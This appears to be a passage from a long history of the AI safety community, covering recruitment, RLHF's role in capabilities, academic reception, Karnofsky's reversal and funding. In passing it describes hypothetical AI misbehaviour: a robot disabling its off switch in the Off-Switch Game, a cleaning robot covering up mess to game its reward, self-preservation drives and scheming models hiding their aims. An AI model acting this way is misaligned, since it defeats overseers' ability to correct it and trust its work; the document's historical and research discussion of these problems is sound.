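Open Philanthropy ran a narrower survey between September and November 2020. It invited people whose careers its staff and advisers thought especially valuable for the long-term future, and 217 answered. Many worked on AI, and others on policy or building the movement. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 39 per cent held or were pursuing a doctorate, and that 61 per cent had studied at one of 15 top-ranked universities. The early AI risk community was recruiting professors' students even though it had little standing with the professors themselves.

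Open Philanthropy asked the respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do. The seven strongest influences were Yudkowsky's writings, the works of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer, the Future of Humanity Institute, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and local groups. LessWrong, counted separately from Yudkowsky's essays, and CFAR ranked slightly lower. Respondents reported bad experiences with rationalist organisations and writings more often than with others.

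Rose warns that the survey covers mainly success stories. Open Philanthropy would not have invited someone who found LessWrong repellent and became a chemist. The ranking of influences also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked about them. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they named influences unprompted.

In its scoring, the funder weighted respondents by its estimate of how much good their careers would do. OpenAI scored much higher with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to receive high weights and to credit their employer. So in autumn 2020, the community's main funder counted jobs at OpenAI among the most valuable its recruits could have.

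### Where the alumni went

MATS publishes the clearest career figures. In 2026 it reported that it had supported more than 500 researchers. It also reported that 80 per cent of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent had co-founded active safety start-ups. One of these start-ups is Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their users. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, believes it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

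These figures don't show how many alumni went to companies, because the 80 per cent includes both safety researchers at companies and civil servants. In an earlier announcement, MATS gave a combined count of more than 200 alumni at employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also the British government's AI Security Institute, the policy research organisation RAND and several non-profits.

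An analysis of a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 breaks down where alumni work by type of employer, but its figures are hard to trust. In the most recent group, 94 per cent of 18 respondents are listed as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap almost completely or one column is wrong. Only 123 people answered the survey, and according to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond. The answers about what alumni thought they had gained are more useful. Respondents mentioned research skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Much of the benefit was therefore help in getting hired, whoever the employer was.

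A hand count of more than 600 alumni of nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS, found about 30 people, or 4.5 per cent, working at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The person who made the count did it quickly and judged many cases by eye. In MATS's own career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful.

One member of MATS's staff guessed that training one new safety researcher would make up for training about 100 new capabilities researchers, though he did not think ten was absurd. Presumably he reasoned that capabilities research already employs so many people that one more changes little. On either figure, a ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher looks excellent. But this assumes that people in safety jobs do not make AI more powerful, which is the subject of the community's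 sharpest internal dispute.

Some senior people have also moved from safety organisations to AI companies. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since 2019, left in 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of Claude, its AI model. Nobody seems to have published a count of such moves in 2025 and 2026, so we cannot tell from his case whether they are becoming more common.

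### Why counting readers is not enough

Greg Brockman belonged to a LessWrong reading group while he worked at Stripe, and later co-founded OpenAI. The forum may not have led him there, because people who already find AGI fascinating are more likely both to read LessWrong and to work on AGI.

As an invented example, suppose an AI company recruits from 10,000 engineers. A thousand of them are fascinated by AGI, and 60 per cent of those read the forum, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The company hires 20 per cent of the fascinated engineers and 1 per cent of the others, whether or not they read the forum.

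| | Fascinated by AGI | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Forum readers | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Engineers hired | 200 | 90 | 290 |
| Forum readers hired | 120 | 9 | 129 |

In this example, forum readers make up 15 per cent of the engineers but 44 per cent of the company's new staff. A reader is about four and a half times as likely as a non-reader to get a job there, even though the forum has no effect. A fair comparison would be between fascinated readers and fascinated non-readers, and the company hires 20 per cent of each group.

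Now suppose that 100 of the fascinated readers would have been indifferent without the forum. The company hires 20 of them, but would have hired only one if the forum hadn't existed. The forum is then responsible for 19 hires, about one in seven of the readers on the staff. If the company has a fixed number of jobs, it would have filled those 19 with other people, and the forum's effect on its research is only the difference between the people it hired and the people it would have hired instead.

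Applying this to a real company would require knowing what its staff cared about before they found the forum. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered these ideas at a median age of 20, before most had settled on a career, so there was plenty of room to influence them. But they were recalling their lives years later, for an organisation that funded many of the influences it listed.

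### Training language models on human preferences

Paul Christiano's career is better documented than most. He had posted on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing serious alignment research by 2013. In 2017 he joined OpenAI full-time, where he helped develop a training method that made chatbots much more useful. He left in early 2021 to return to theory, and in 2024 the US government put him in charge of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute.

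The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second program, the reward model, to give any answer A a score r(A) that fits these choices. According to the reward model, the chance that a person prefers A to B is:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the chance is about 73 per cent, and if it scores two points more, the chance is 88 per cent. The researchers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, without asking a person about each one.

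Christiano saw this as a first step. Most of the simple alignment strategies he could think of involved people judging what an AI does and training it to do more of what they approve of. But people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand, and a capable system could produce answers that merely look good. He hoped to deal with that by giving the human judges AI assistants, an idea he called iterated amplification. Nobody could test any of this until the basic method worked. Christiano had considered simulating the human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real feedback from the start.

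Christiano and his colleagues first taught simulated agents simple behaviours. Teams at OpenAI then applied the method to language models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better than the original.

### Ngo's charge against the alignment researchers

Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers played a major part in making AI more powerful, and that "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning as a result. He knew many of the people involved from his time at DeepMind and OpenAI. He thinks the published work on human feedback is very close to what a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capability would have done.

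His second example is the scaling of language models. Amodei pushed OpenAI to go from GPT-2 to the much larger GPT-3, arguing in part that alignment researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with. Before he left, he also helped release a paper on scaling laws, showing that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing power grow. A company can therefore train small models and extend the curve to estimate how a huge one will perform before paying for it. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj argues that nobody would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training without that assurance. henryaj, who is an effective altruist, admits that all this might have happened anyway.

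OpenAI's John Schulman, who was sympathetic to safety, led work on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment research, since a model that can check facts might be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined him. ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", reused much of the project's code.

DeepMind had paid little attention to language models until it hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI. Its leaders expected intelligence to come from agents that learn in games and virtual worlds. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which Ngo quotes, Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and then led work on Sparrow, a version trained on human feedback. Hassabis later said he had thought the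 method too easy to work.

Anthropic, which Amodei founded with other former OpenAI staff, used its first paper to describe a general assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that its researchers were building a new kind of product to have something to align. They had already answered this objection in the paper, arguing that earlier researchers had a good excuse for working on theory or toy problems, because capable general systems did not exist, but that this excuse was gone.

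Ngo is also suspicious of the argument from "overhang", the idea that unused resources build up and make later progress dangerously sudden. For example, if chips become cheap while nobody trains large models, the first person to try could leap ahead. On this view, making progress early is safer because it uses up the easy gains. Ngo objects that people applied the argument to whatever they were already working on and assumed that something else would limit the pace. Some used it to defend faster progress in algorithms and others to defend more investment or wider public awareness, but if they all succeed, nothing is left to slow the technology down.

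Ngo makes a strong case that people worried about AI safety sped up the development of language models, but a weaker case that the forums caused this by recruiting them. Amodei knew the effective altruists around GiveWell by 2011, but Ngo does not show that LessWrong led Amodei, Schulman or Irving into AI. Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, who led the work on the first GPT model, were not alignment researchers.

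### Christiano's defence and the disagreement over its size

Christiano still defends the work. He thinks researchers learn more by building basic solutions and watching them fail than by arguing about problems nobody has observed, and that more ambitious methods need the same ingredients. He also denies that human feedback mattered much to ChatGPT's success. He argues that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples written by people, worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI gave the public an easy way to talk to a model that was already better than most people realised.

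Ngo answers with OpenAI's results. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He assumes OpenAI had already trained the larger model on good examples, in which case the result would count heavily against Christiano. But OpenAI's sentence mentions only GPT-3. If that means the original model, the result shows that some training on people's wishes helps enormously, but not whether imitating good examples would have done nearly as well.

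Oliver Habryka judged the work far more harmful than Christiano did. He guessed that ChatGPT did as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of human feedback. He pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had built the same training system by the time ChatGPT came out, apart from Anthropic, where many of the staff were the same people. Christiano replied that the public would have discovered how good the models were anyway by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, a few months later. He also complained that giving every decision that much credit would add up to many times the progress that actually occurred.

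Christiano guesses that his work between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He places himself among the 100 people who did the most to speed up progress, but not among the top ten.

Even if he is right about himself, the group's effect could be much larger. If 30 safety-minded researchers each brought powerful AI forward by five days, and the effects simply added up, together they would have brought it forward by five months. Christiano would expect less, because people working on the same problem at the same time get in each other's way. Ngo would expect more, because the rival who would supposedly have done the work anyway was often another alignment researcher making the same excuse. That is a good reason to judge the group's choices together, but it doesn't show how long companies without any such researchers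 would have taken.

Most researchers in the field seem to side with Christiano, at least about the present. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) covers about 375 respondents to two surveys, one of alignment researchers and one of effective altruists. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* interprets the responses to mean that alignment researchers thought capabilities research was moving too fast for their own work to speed it up much. They also expected their colleagues to be more worried about this than the colleagues were. These researchers are well informed, but they were judging whether their own jobs do harm.

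Ngo says that problem affected him too. He admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once downvoted a post criticising the community's silence about AI companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He thinks researchers had so many scenarios to choose from that they could nearly always find one in which the work they wanted to do was good for safety. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, disagreed. He thought Ngo's approach would lead researchers to pass over simple methods without studying them, which he considered bad science.

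At a retreat in early 2023, the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague discussed ways to make language models better at long tasks, such as giving them space to write out intermediate steps. The group published none of them, because they seemed likely to make AI more powerful, and went back to theory. One member recalls that the group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and that it got almost no credit for withholding the ideas.

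## How academic machine learning received the argument

Early in 2015, soon after the Puerto Rico conference, a reporter asked Andrew Ng about the warnings coming from Musk and Stephen Hawking. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was now chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not try to stop AI from turning evil because it would be like tackling overpopulation on Mars, which people might have to do in a few hundred years but could do nothing useful about yet. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 and said he expected advanced robots to take people's jobs.

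Ng had a technical reason for thinking the danger was remote. Translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they still translated worse than people. He concluded that human learning works very differently and that human-level AI would need new ideas. But he was answering a claim about machines that become conscious or evil, and Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on either. Even if the danger was remote, people would have to start work well before AGI was close if learning to control it takes longer than building it, as Shane Legg had told Yudkowsky he expected.

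Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, took a similar line that February. He told Lee Gomes, in *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, that some dangers were worth worrying about today, while others were so far off that people could only write science fiction about them. He did not rule out human-level AI. He was more scornful a year later, in a Facebook post that he marked as not entirely serious and that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He compared a robot takeover to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off, and said engineers would have to make many stupid mistakes in a row to build one.

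LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that animals want to dominate one another because evolution gave them a survival instinct, which AI never needed. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor whose textbook had cited Yudkowsky, answered on Facebook that a robot ordered to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct. LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards. By then they disagreed mainly about engineers, whom LeCun trusted to notice and correct a bad goal. Russell doubted that engineers could foresee everything they had left out of a goal.

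### Why few researchers engaged

The Institute gave academics little to review. Holden Karnofsky noted in 2012 that it published few papers for the size of its staff, who seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. He also found its informal arguments too vague to rebut rigorously, because each objection had several possible answers and the Institute had not said which one it would defend. In the discussion of his review, a reader proposed that the Institute state one of its claims as a theorem and submit the proof to computer scientists. Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe the claim in the form the reader had given it, and explained his view in prose.

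The argument also had little to do with the systems that researchers were building. A student improving an image classifier in 2012 could not test an idea about superintelligence on it, and the Institute itself expected safe AI to need a very different design.

Karnofsky gathered from friends in machine learning that many of their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk, or reluctant to discuss it for fear of seeming unserious. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

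Not everyone dismissed the argument. When Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed in 2011 whether anyone with relevant expertise took the Institute seriously, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks had told an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right. Karnofsky was looking for much broader support than one such remark.

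Celebrity supporters probably made researchers more embarrassed by the argument, since reporters usually asked them about extinction because Musk or Hawking had mentioned it. But most of the field's coolness toward the argument predates these supporters, since general AI already seemed eccentric when Legg and Hassabis were planning DeepMind.

### Karnofsky's 2012 review

Karnofsky left the best record of how the lack of support affected a donor. He first heard of Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that it would not necessarily share human values. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors.

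In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) supposed that the Institute had built an AI it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked the proof. He would still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them in stages.

Karnofsky also argued that the Institute had ignored a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. Any program that works out which action would most increase some quantity could likewise show that action to a person or carry it out. He called the first kind of program a tool and the second an agent. He thought that a tool has no reason to deceive its user, and that a sufficiently capable one could help people solve the problem of Friendly AI.

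His remaining objection was that the Institute's theory mattered only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump. If specialised programs improved gradually, they might change the world so much that earlier theory became useless. He compared the Institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

A system administrator in the comments gave a good practical reply to the tool objection. When one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer, because he has other work to do. People would be tempted to turn a reliable tool into an agent for the same reason. Another reader pointed out that a person might follow a long, complicated plan without understanding where it led, in which case displaying the plan offers little protection.

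Karnofsky then turned to the organisation. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong post that reprints this part for discussion, includes his complaint about a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the Institute's budget was $541,080. But the lack of impressive endorsements worried him most. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both speak at the Summit, he thought they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation, while Kurzweil trusted in transparency and strong institutions. The Institute's most famous associates were therefore little help in persuading donors who checked their views.

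Muehlhauser had read a draft of Karnofsky's case against the Institute and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in print. He said that when he became executive director and called the Institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Karnofsky also thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded an AI company, and Cari Tuna, who later funded AI safety work, for reading a draft.

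### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky published a short account of his reversal, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, in September 2016, and a fuller one in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if the relevant experts ignored the Institute, they presumably had strong counterarguments that they did not think worth their time to state. He had guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them.

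Karnofsky began to doubt this in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. They could describe their colleagues' lack of interest but seldom gave a concrete reason for it. Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance, thought it resembled what the Institute had been saying for years, and expected researchers to ignore or attack it, but public figures praised it. Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", and friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The published criticisms did not persuade him, and none that he saw made his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference settled the matter for him.

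Progress in AI also weakened Karnofsky's technical objection. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so an effective agent may be easier to build this way than an effective tool. Karnofsky had also relied on users being able to inspect a tool's reasoning, but researchers struggled to see why neural networks produced their answers.

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field covered the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Experts' silence is evidence against an argument only if they would have spoken up for a good one, and these experts had mostly not considered it. This lesson can mislead, because many cranks also say that experts have failed to engage with them. Karnofsky meant to investigate such people sooner and demand less proof that experts had not looked at their arguments,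 not to trust them.

Karnofsky accepted the argument about eight years after he first heard it. The lack of endorsements caused only part of the delay. GiveWell did not announce its programme for less proven causes until September 2011, and Karnofsky had doubts about the Institute's competence that a professor's support would not have removed. He was also put off by the staff's belief that they might build AGI themselves well before anyone else. Even so, he names his changed view of the experts as the most important factor in his accepting the argument. Winning over a few respected researchers around 2010 might have brought Open Philanthropy's support forward by a couple of years.

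### Russell and the move into universities

Researchers listened to Russell when he made arguments they had ignored from Yudkowsky. In *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), a short essay for the website Edge, he left consciousness out of the argument and described a familiar fault in optimisation, which is that a program that maximises a quantity often pushes the variables left out of that quantity to extreme values. For example, software that drives a taxi and is scored only on arrival time will drive as fast as it can, because nobody included the passengers' safety in the score. A more capable program exploits the omission more thoroughly. Russell wanted the field to change its aim from building intelligence to building intelligence that shares human values.

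In August 2016, by the dating in Belfield (2020), *Activism by the AI Community*, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley. Its researchers worked on machines that are unsure what people want and have to learn it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues, shows why that might help. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person knows U and allows only actions that are worth having, the three choices are worth on average:

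- go ahead: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- let the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

Suppose a robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to an action being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance to its doing 20 points of harm. Going ahead is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average. Letting a person decide is worth 6, because the person permits the action if it is good and stops it if it is harmful. The robot therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone. But if it is certain that the action is worth 10, deferring to the person gains it nothing, and if it also expects the person to make mistakes, it does better to disable the switch. Russell's group turned Legg's 2008 warning about shutdown into a problem that computer scientists could solve, extend or criticise, and published it at a mainstream AI conference.

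*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, went further towards ordinary machine learning. The four included Christiano and Schulman. The authors wrote that nobody needed to invoke superintelligence to discuss accidents, and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They imagined a cleaning robot instead, and asked how to handle five kinds of trouble:

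- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- *Reward hacking.* It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- *Scalable oversight.* Its owner has no time to check every object it throws away.
- *Safe exploration.* While trying out mopping methods, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift.* It learned to clean offices and then goes to work in a factory, where the same habits are dangerous.

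A graduate student could run an experiment on any of these five problems with existing software. Much of the later academic work on safety took up one of them, but a researcher could now work on AI safety for years without having a view about extinction.

Universities also gave the subject an authority that MIRI had never had. Belfield thinks AI researchers can influence companies and governments partly because outsiders recognise their expertise, and MIRI's staff had few of the credentials outsiders look for.

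### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak more freely about AI. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reports that when an interviewer asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but he no longer did.

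Bengio was more guarded at first and said that current systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk. But in 2023 he, like Hinton, shortened his estimate for human-level AI, from decades or centuries to between a few years and a couple of decades. That May both men signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

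LeCun did not change his position. He called the fear of an AI takeover a projection of human nature onto machines and later, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, described existential fears as "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult".

Hinton and Bengio gave the subject more standing than the Institute had in two decades, but the Institute can claim only limited credit. Both men said they changed their views because of what the new language models could do. They had not spoken out during the years when the arguments were already available, though the arguments probably shaped what they feared once they expected powerful AI soon.

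### What the surveys found

Researchers' private opinions changed less abruptly than these public statements suggest. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace and once housed at MIRI. It has asked authors at leading machine learning conferences the same core questions three times, most recently for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| Survey year | Respondents | Year by which AI has an even chance of beating people at every task | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
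|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% | 70% |

The forecast date in the surveys hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Progress in AI is the obvious explanation. Support for safety research, however, rose almost entirely before ChatGPT, in the years when Russell, Amodei and others were presenting safety as a normal research subject. That is the best sign in the surveys that arguments had an effect, although AI also improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022.

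In surveys of machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the chance of disaster was already 5 per cent in 2016, when talking about extinction could still embarrass a researcher, and it was the same in 2023. That year, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Most people who received the surveys did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI's future.

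Severin Field, a fellow on a Cambridge AI safety programme, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience to find the reasons behind these opinions (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). They were about a tenth of those he had emailed, and two thirds of the respondents were academics. The answers fell into two clusters. One group thought of AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, much as Karnofsky had in 2012. The other expected advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself.

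| Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

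Many respondents evidently thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that others exaggerate the risk. Field also asked whether respondents knew the community's vocabulary. Only 21 per cent knew much about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the tendency that the paperclip example illustrates, and 63 per cent had at most heard the term. People who did not know the vocabulary tended to worry less. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

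Field suggests that much scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. His figures could equally mean that worried people learn the vocabulary. The link is also weak, since knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Roughly a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, and Field had recruited most of them from his own programme.

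Field's reading experiment tested more directly whether arguments change minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article on AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. One complained that a reading relied on the same sort of extrapolation as Kurzweil's books. The test was weak, since respondents read for only a few minutes and only 87 people finished that part, but it does not support the hope that a clear explanation of the argument would persuade most sceptics.

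Who makes the argument may matter more. When the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022, they preferred technical material by machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing, the kind the early community had mostly produced.

### A field that publishes outside journals

Russell's move into universities did not make AI safety an academic field. *Transformer*, an online publication about AI funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reports that safety researchers work mostly at companies and non-profits and often publish first on LessWrong or the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told *Transformer* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Academics also complain about peer review. Some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT, and most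 machine learning researchers now post papers online before any review.

Safety researchers outside universities often write for one another rather than for academics. When Krueger asked some of them why they did not submit papers to machine learning conferences, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. *Transformer* reports several problems with this. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety world reinvent existing methods. A group of researchers fears that studies of "scheming", in which an AI hides its aims from its makers, are repeating the mistakes of 1970s scientists who taught apes to sign and read too much into what the animals did. Colleagues who share funders, houses and friends may not notice when they agree too easily.

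Those are good reasons to want outside reviewers, but they don't show that the work is worse than it would have been in universities, which could not have paid for the computing power. Academic interest in safety has also grown, and Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" among students.

Richard Ngo draws almost the opposite lesson. He thinks the community tried too hard to make its ideas acceptable to machine learning researchers, whose existing concepts did not fit those ideas. In the 2010s, for instance, machine learning researchers expected to give a system its goal by writing a reward function. Telling it what to do in plain English made no sense to them, though people now do so every day. "Situational awareness", an AI's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it, puzzled them just as much. Ngo says that explaining such concepts before any system displayed them was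 slow and thankless, and that researchers who did accept one seldom followed its implications, which might have threatened their careers.

Ngo believes that translating the ideas into the language of machine learning also damaged them. His example is "goal misgeneralisation", a term for an AI learning the wrong goal from its training. The term implies that there was one correct way to generalise, but the examples an AI sees in training fit many different goals, and Ngo thinks the real difficulty is that no single answer is right. He now thinks less of his own paper presenting alignment in the language of deep learning. He also considers it a significant mistake that he and Open Philanthropy pressed others to engage with machine learning on its own terms.

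One of Ngo's examples is a 2023 project in which OpenAI researchers used a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Ngo thought at the time the approach was unpromising. A commenter on his essay recalled that the project was meant to let ordinary machine learning researchers contribute to alignment, and agreed that this had not worked out.

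Ngo concedes that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and better read. He says that the community's concepts won acceptance because they described language models better than the old concepts did. The researchers' resistance may therefore have a simpler explanation, which is that they were waiting to see the models before changing their minds, as scientists normally do. Waiting would be hard to defend, though, if the first dangerous system gave them no time to correct it.

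## What the technology fortunes paid for, and the dependence they created

By 2015 Thiel was losing interest in MIRI, and universities and governments paid for almost no research on the dangers of AGI. That year Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* estimates that Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023. Now called Coefficient Giving, it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

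### A few donors and their totals

The field's early budgets were small. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017, and 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million in 2019. The main donors are easier to trace from 2023 onward, although the counts differ.

| Funder (millions of dollars for AI safety) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
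|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving (mainly Moskovitz and Tuna) | 46 | 64 or 168 | 351 or 400 | over 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Tallinn) | 30 | 13 | 35 | 20–40 |
| Longview Philanthropy (advises several donors) | – | – | 60 | 350 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | – | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | 0 | 250 |

The lower figure for 2024 comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a forum post that estimates each donor's spending. The higher figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It includes security work and training for newcomers, which probably explains much of the gap.

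Most of the 2025 and 2026 figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of what the listed funders gave in 2025. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expect to give far more. Together, the three would still supply about nine tenths of the money.

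The funders are also less independent of one another than the list suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals, got about 40 per cent of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Moskovitz and Tallinn have both put money into a new fund that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026.

The largest single gift came from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute tokens with a paper value of about $665 million. Nobody could have sold that many at the quoted price, and by one rough estimate the institute might raise $300 million from them and spend it over ten years.

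### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger deal in which it would give $10 million a year for three years and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week.

*OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI. Its staff thought their work on AI would matter most if AI transformed society within about twenty years, and in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. They knew of only two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, that had top researchers, were advancing the field and openly aimed to build such AI. Like Scott Alexander, they had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI as widely as possible,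 but by 2017 they knew of no clear remaining disagreement. They expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what OpenAI bought with the money.

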